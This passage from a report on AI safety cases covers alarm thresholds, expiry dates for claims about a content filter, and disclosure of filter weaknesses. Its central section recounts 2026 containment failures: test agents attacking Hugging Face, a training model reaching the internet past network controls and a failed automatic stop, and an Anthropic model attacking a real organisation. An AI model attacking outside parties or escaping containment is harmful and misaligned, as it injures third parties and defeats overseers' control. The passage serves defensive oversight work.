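A false alarm might take a day to investigate, or stop business for a day if the response is automatic, while a late alarm lets attackers use a working method for another week. It makes sense to set two thresholds, so that an engineer reviews the results after four failures and access is restricted automatically after eight.

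This indicator can't detect a method the testers don't know about. Reading random conversations could reveal one, but slowly. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request that got through, reviewers who read 2,000 a week will need five weeks on average to find the first. Software can select suspicious conversations for them, but it may miss the same requests the filter missed. A bug bounty could well be faster.

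OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing the activity. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In another case, quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI made the first version of its controls strict and later adjusted them to cut unnecessary interruptions. Starting strict seems sensible, provided someone checks what each adjustment would have missed.

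### Choosing an expiry date

An expiry date is a backstop for when no indicator has raised an alarm and nobody has reported anything. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule for systems about which nothing else is known: after n hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. A simple formula that agrees with this rule gives the chance of no failure during a further period m:

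n / (n + m)

If M's filter has been in use for four months without a known gap, it has an 80% chance of lasting another month and a 33% chance of lasting another eight. After only one month, the chance of eight more would be 11%. C1's expiry date, almost eight months after the test, was therefore much too late for a new filter. The developer could start with a one-month expiry period and lengthen it as the filter goes longer without a known gap.

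The formula is crude because it ignores what the developer knows about the filter and assumes that attackers always try equally hard, when a single news story might attract hundreds of them. Short periods also take more staff time. If a test takes two people a week, monthly tests use 24 person-weeks a year and six-monthly tests use four. The developer can reduce this work by giving short expiry dates only to claims about attackers. C2 could reasonably last longer, as long as the team holds regular drills.

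### Containment failures in 2026

A safeguard may have to withstand attacks from the AI model itself. OpenAI had two containment failures in the summer and autumn of 2026, and in both cases people had relied on an assumption that proved false. The September details come from Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and most of the July details come from OpenAI.

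| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agents in a test attacked the AI company Hugging Face | A research model in training consulted an outside chatbot |
| False assumption | It was enough to concentrate monitoring on the runs that seemed riskiest | Network controls kept the model off the internet, and an automatic stop would work if they didn't |
| How it came to light | The victim disclosed the attack | OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes |
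| How long work stopped | Two weeks for one kind of training, longer for some other work | 11 days |
| What changed | Stronger isolation, and monitoring for many more runs that use tools | Two independent blocks, either of which would have been enough, and training without internet access |

In July, OpenAI was already monitoring its internal deployments and its largest training runs, so a claim that it monitored its riskiest work would have seemed well supported. But the argument also needed a claim that no other run could do comparable harm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause on 20 July, according to its technical report. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks. This was the first time it had paused any part of development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's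 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

By September, the new monitoring let OpenAI learn of the problem in minutes instead of days, and a person began to review it three minutes after the alert. But the automatic stop failed, which caused confusion, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff missed the 30-minute deadline by about two hours. A safety case could easily have claimed that OpenAI stops dangerous runs within an hour and cited the existence of the automatic stop as evidence, but only a drill with a real run would have tested that claim.

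During the September pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of the research environment, and gave them source code and hints. The agents found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about, and OpenAI repaired them before training resumed on 1 October. This is stronger evidence than a test with uninformed attackers, but OpenAI itself judged the new protections sufficient. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs when they published in October. OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps, so a claim about containment should expire with each more capable model, even if the protections stay the same.

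A false assumption can survive much longer if nobody monitors it. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that one of its models had attacked a real organisation in January, during a test that was supposed to be offline. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, someone had configured the test environment incorrectly, as in three incidents Anthropic had already disclosed. Ryan reports that Anthropic has since temporarily stopped many tests that involve internet access and introduced real-time monitoring for web-search tests that need internet access. In a safety case, "the test environment is offline" should be a claim with an indicator, because a program can check it before every test by trying to reach the internet, and cancel the test if it connects.

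### What to publish about an open defeater

M's developer can disclose that there is a problem without publishing the method behind D3, which would let anyone copy it. If the developer publishes nothing, customers will keep relying on a claim that it knows is false.

Software companies have long handled flaws through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, and the two publish the details only after the maker has fixed it. For example, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. OpenAI told Brotli's developers, who then released fixed versions and a public record. In *From bugs to bypasses*, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explore how far this approach suits AI.

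AI safeguards differ from most software in two ways that favour more secrecy about attack methods. First, M's customers don't need to hear about a flaw, because a repair on the developer's servers protects them all at once, whereas a company that uses Brotli has to install the new version itself. Second, a method that worked on M may also work on models whose weights are public, and AISI points out that nobody can patch those. Publishing the method could therefore do harm even after the developer has repaired M.

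| Audience | While D3 is open | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and the public | That C1 no longer holds, since when, and what the developer has restricted | The failure rate, the dates and the result of the new test |
| Other developers at risk | The method, in confidence | The repair, if it might help them |
| Auditor | Everything | Everything |

The public notice can be short:

> On 9 December 2026 we learned of a weakness in the filter for M 1.0. We no longer claim that the filter blocks at least 99% of harmful requests. Until we have repaired and tested the filter, only verified customers can use M. Our auditor has the details. We will publish an update by 16 December.

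Evaluators sometimes also withhold the name of the system. AISI reports its times without naming most of the systems, and the New York Times journalists behind The Star's article agreed not to name a system that had given instructions for making a lethal mixture. Withholding the name protects the public from people who would try that system next, but the system's customers can't tell that they are affected. A developer has less excuse for silence about its own product, since it can restrict access before it publishes the notice.

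Developers could misuse secrecy to hide an embarrassing failure. The promised update and the auditor's dated copy make this harder, because the developer can't later misstate when it learned of the weakness. If attackers are already using the method, secrecy protects very little, and customers need enough information to check their own accounts for misuse. Before anyone publishes details, the researcher who reported the method should get a chance to try it on the repaired filter.
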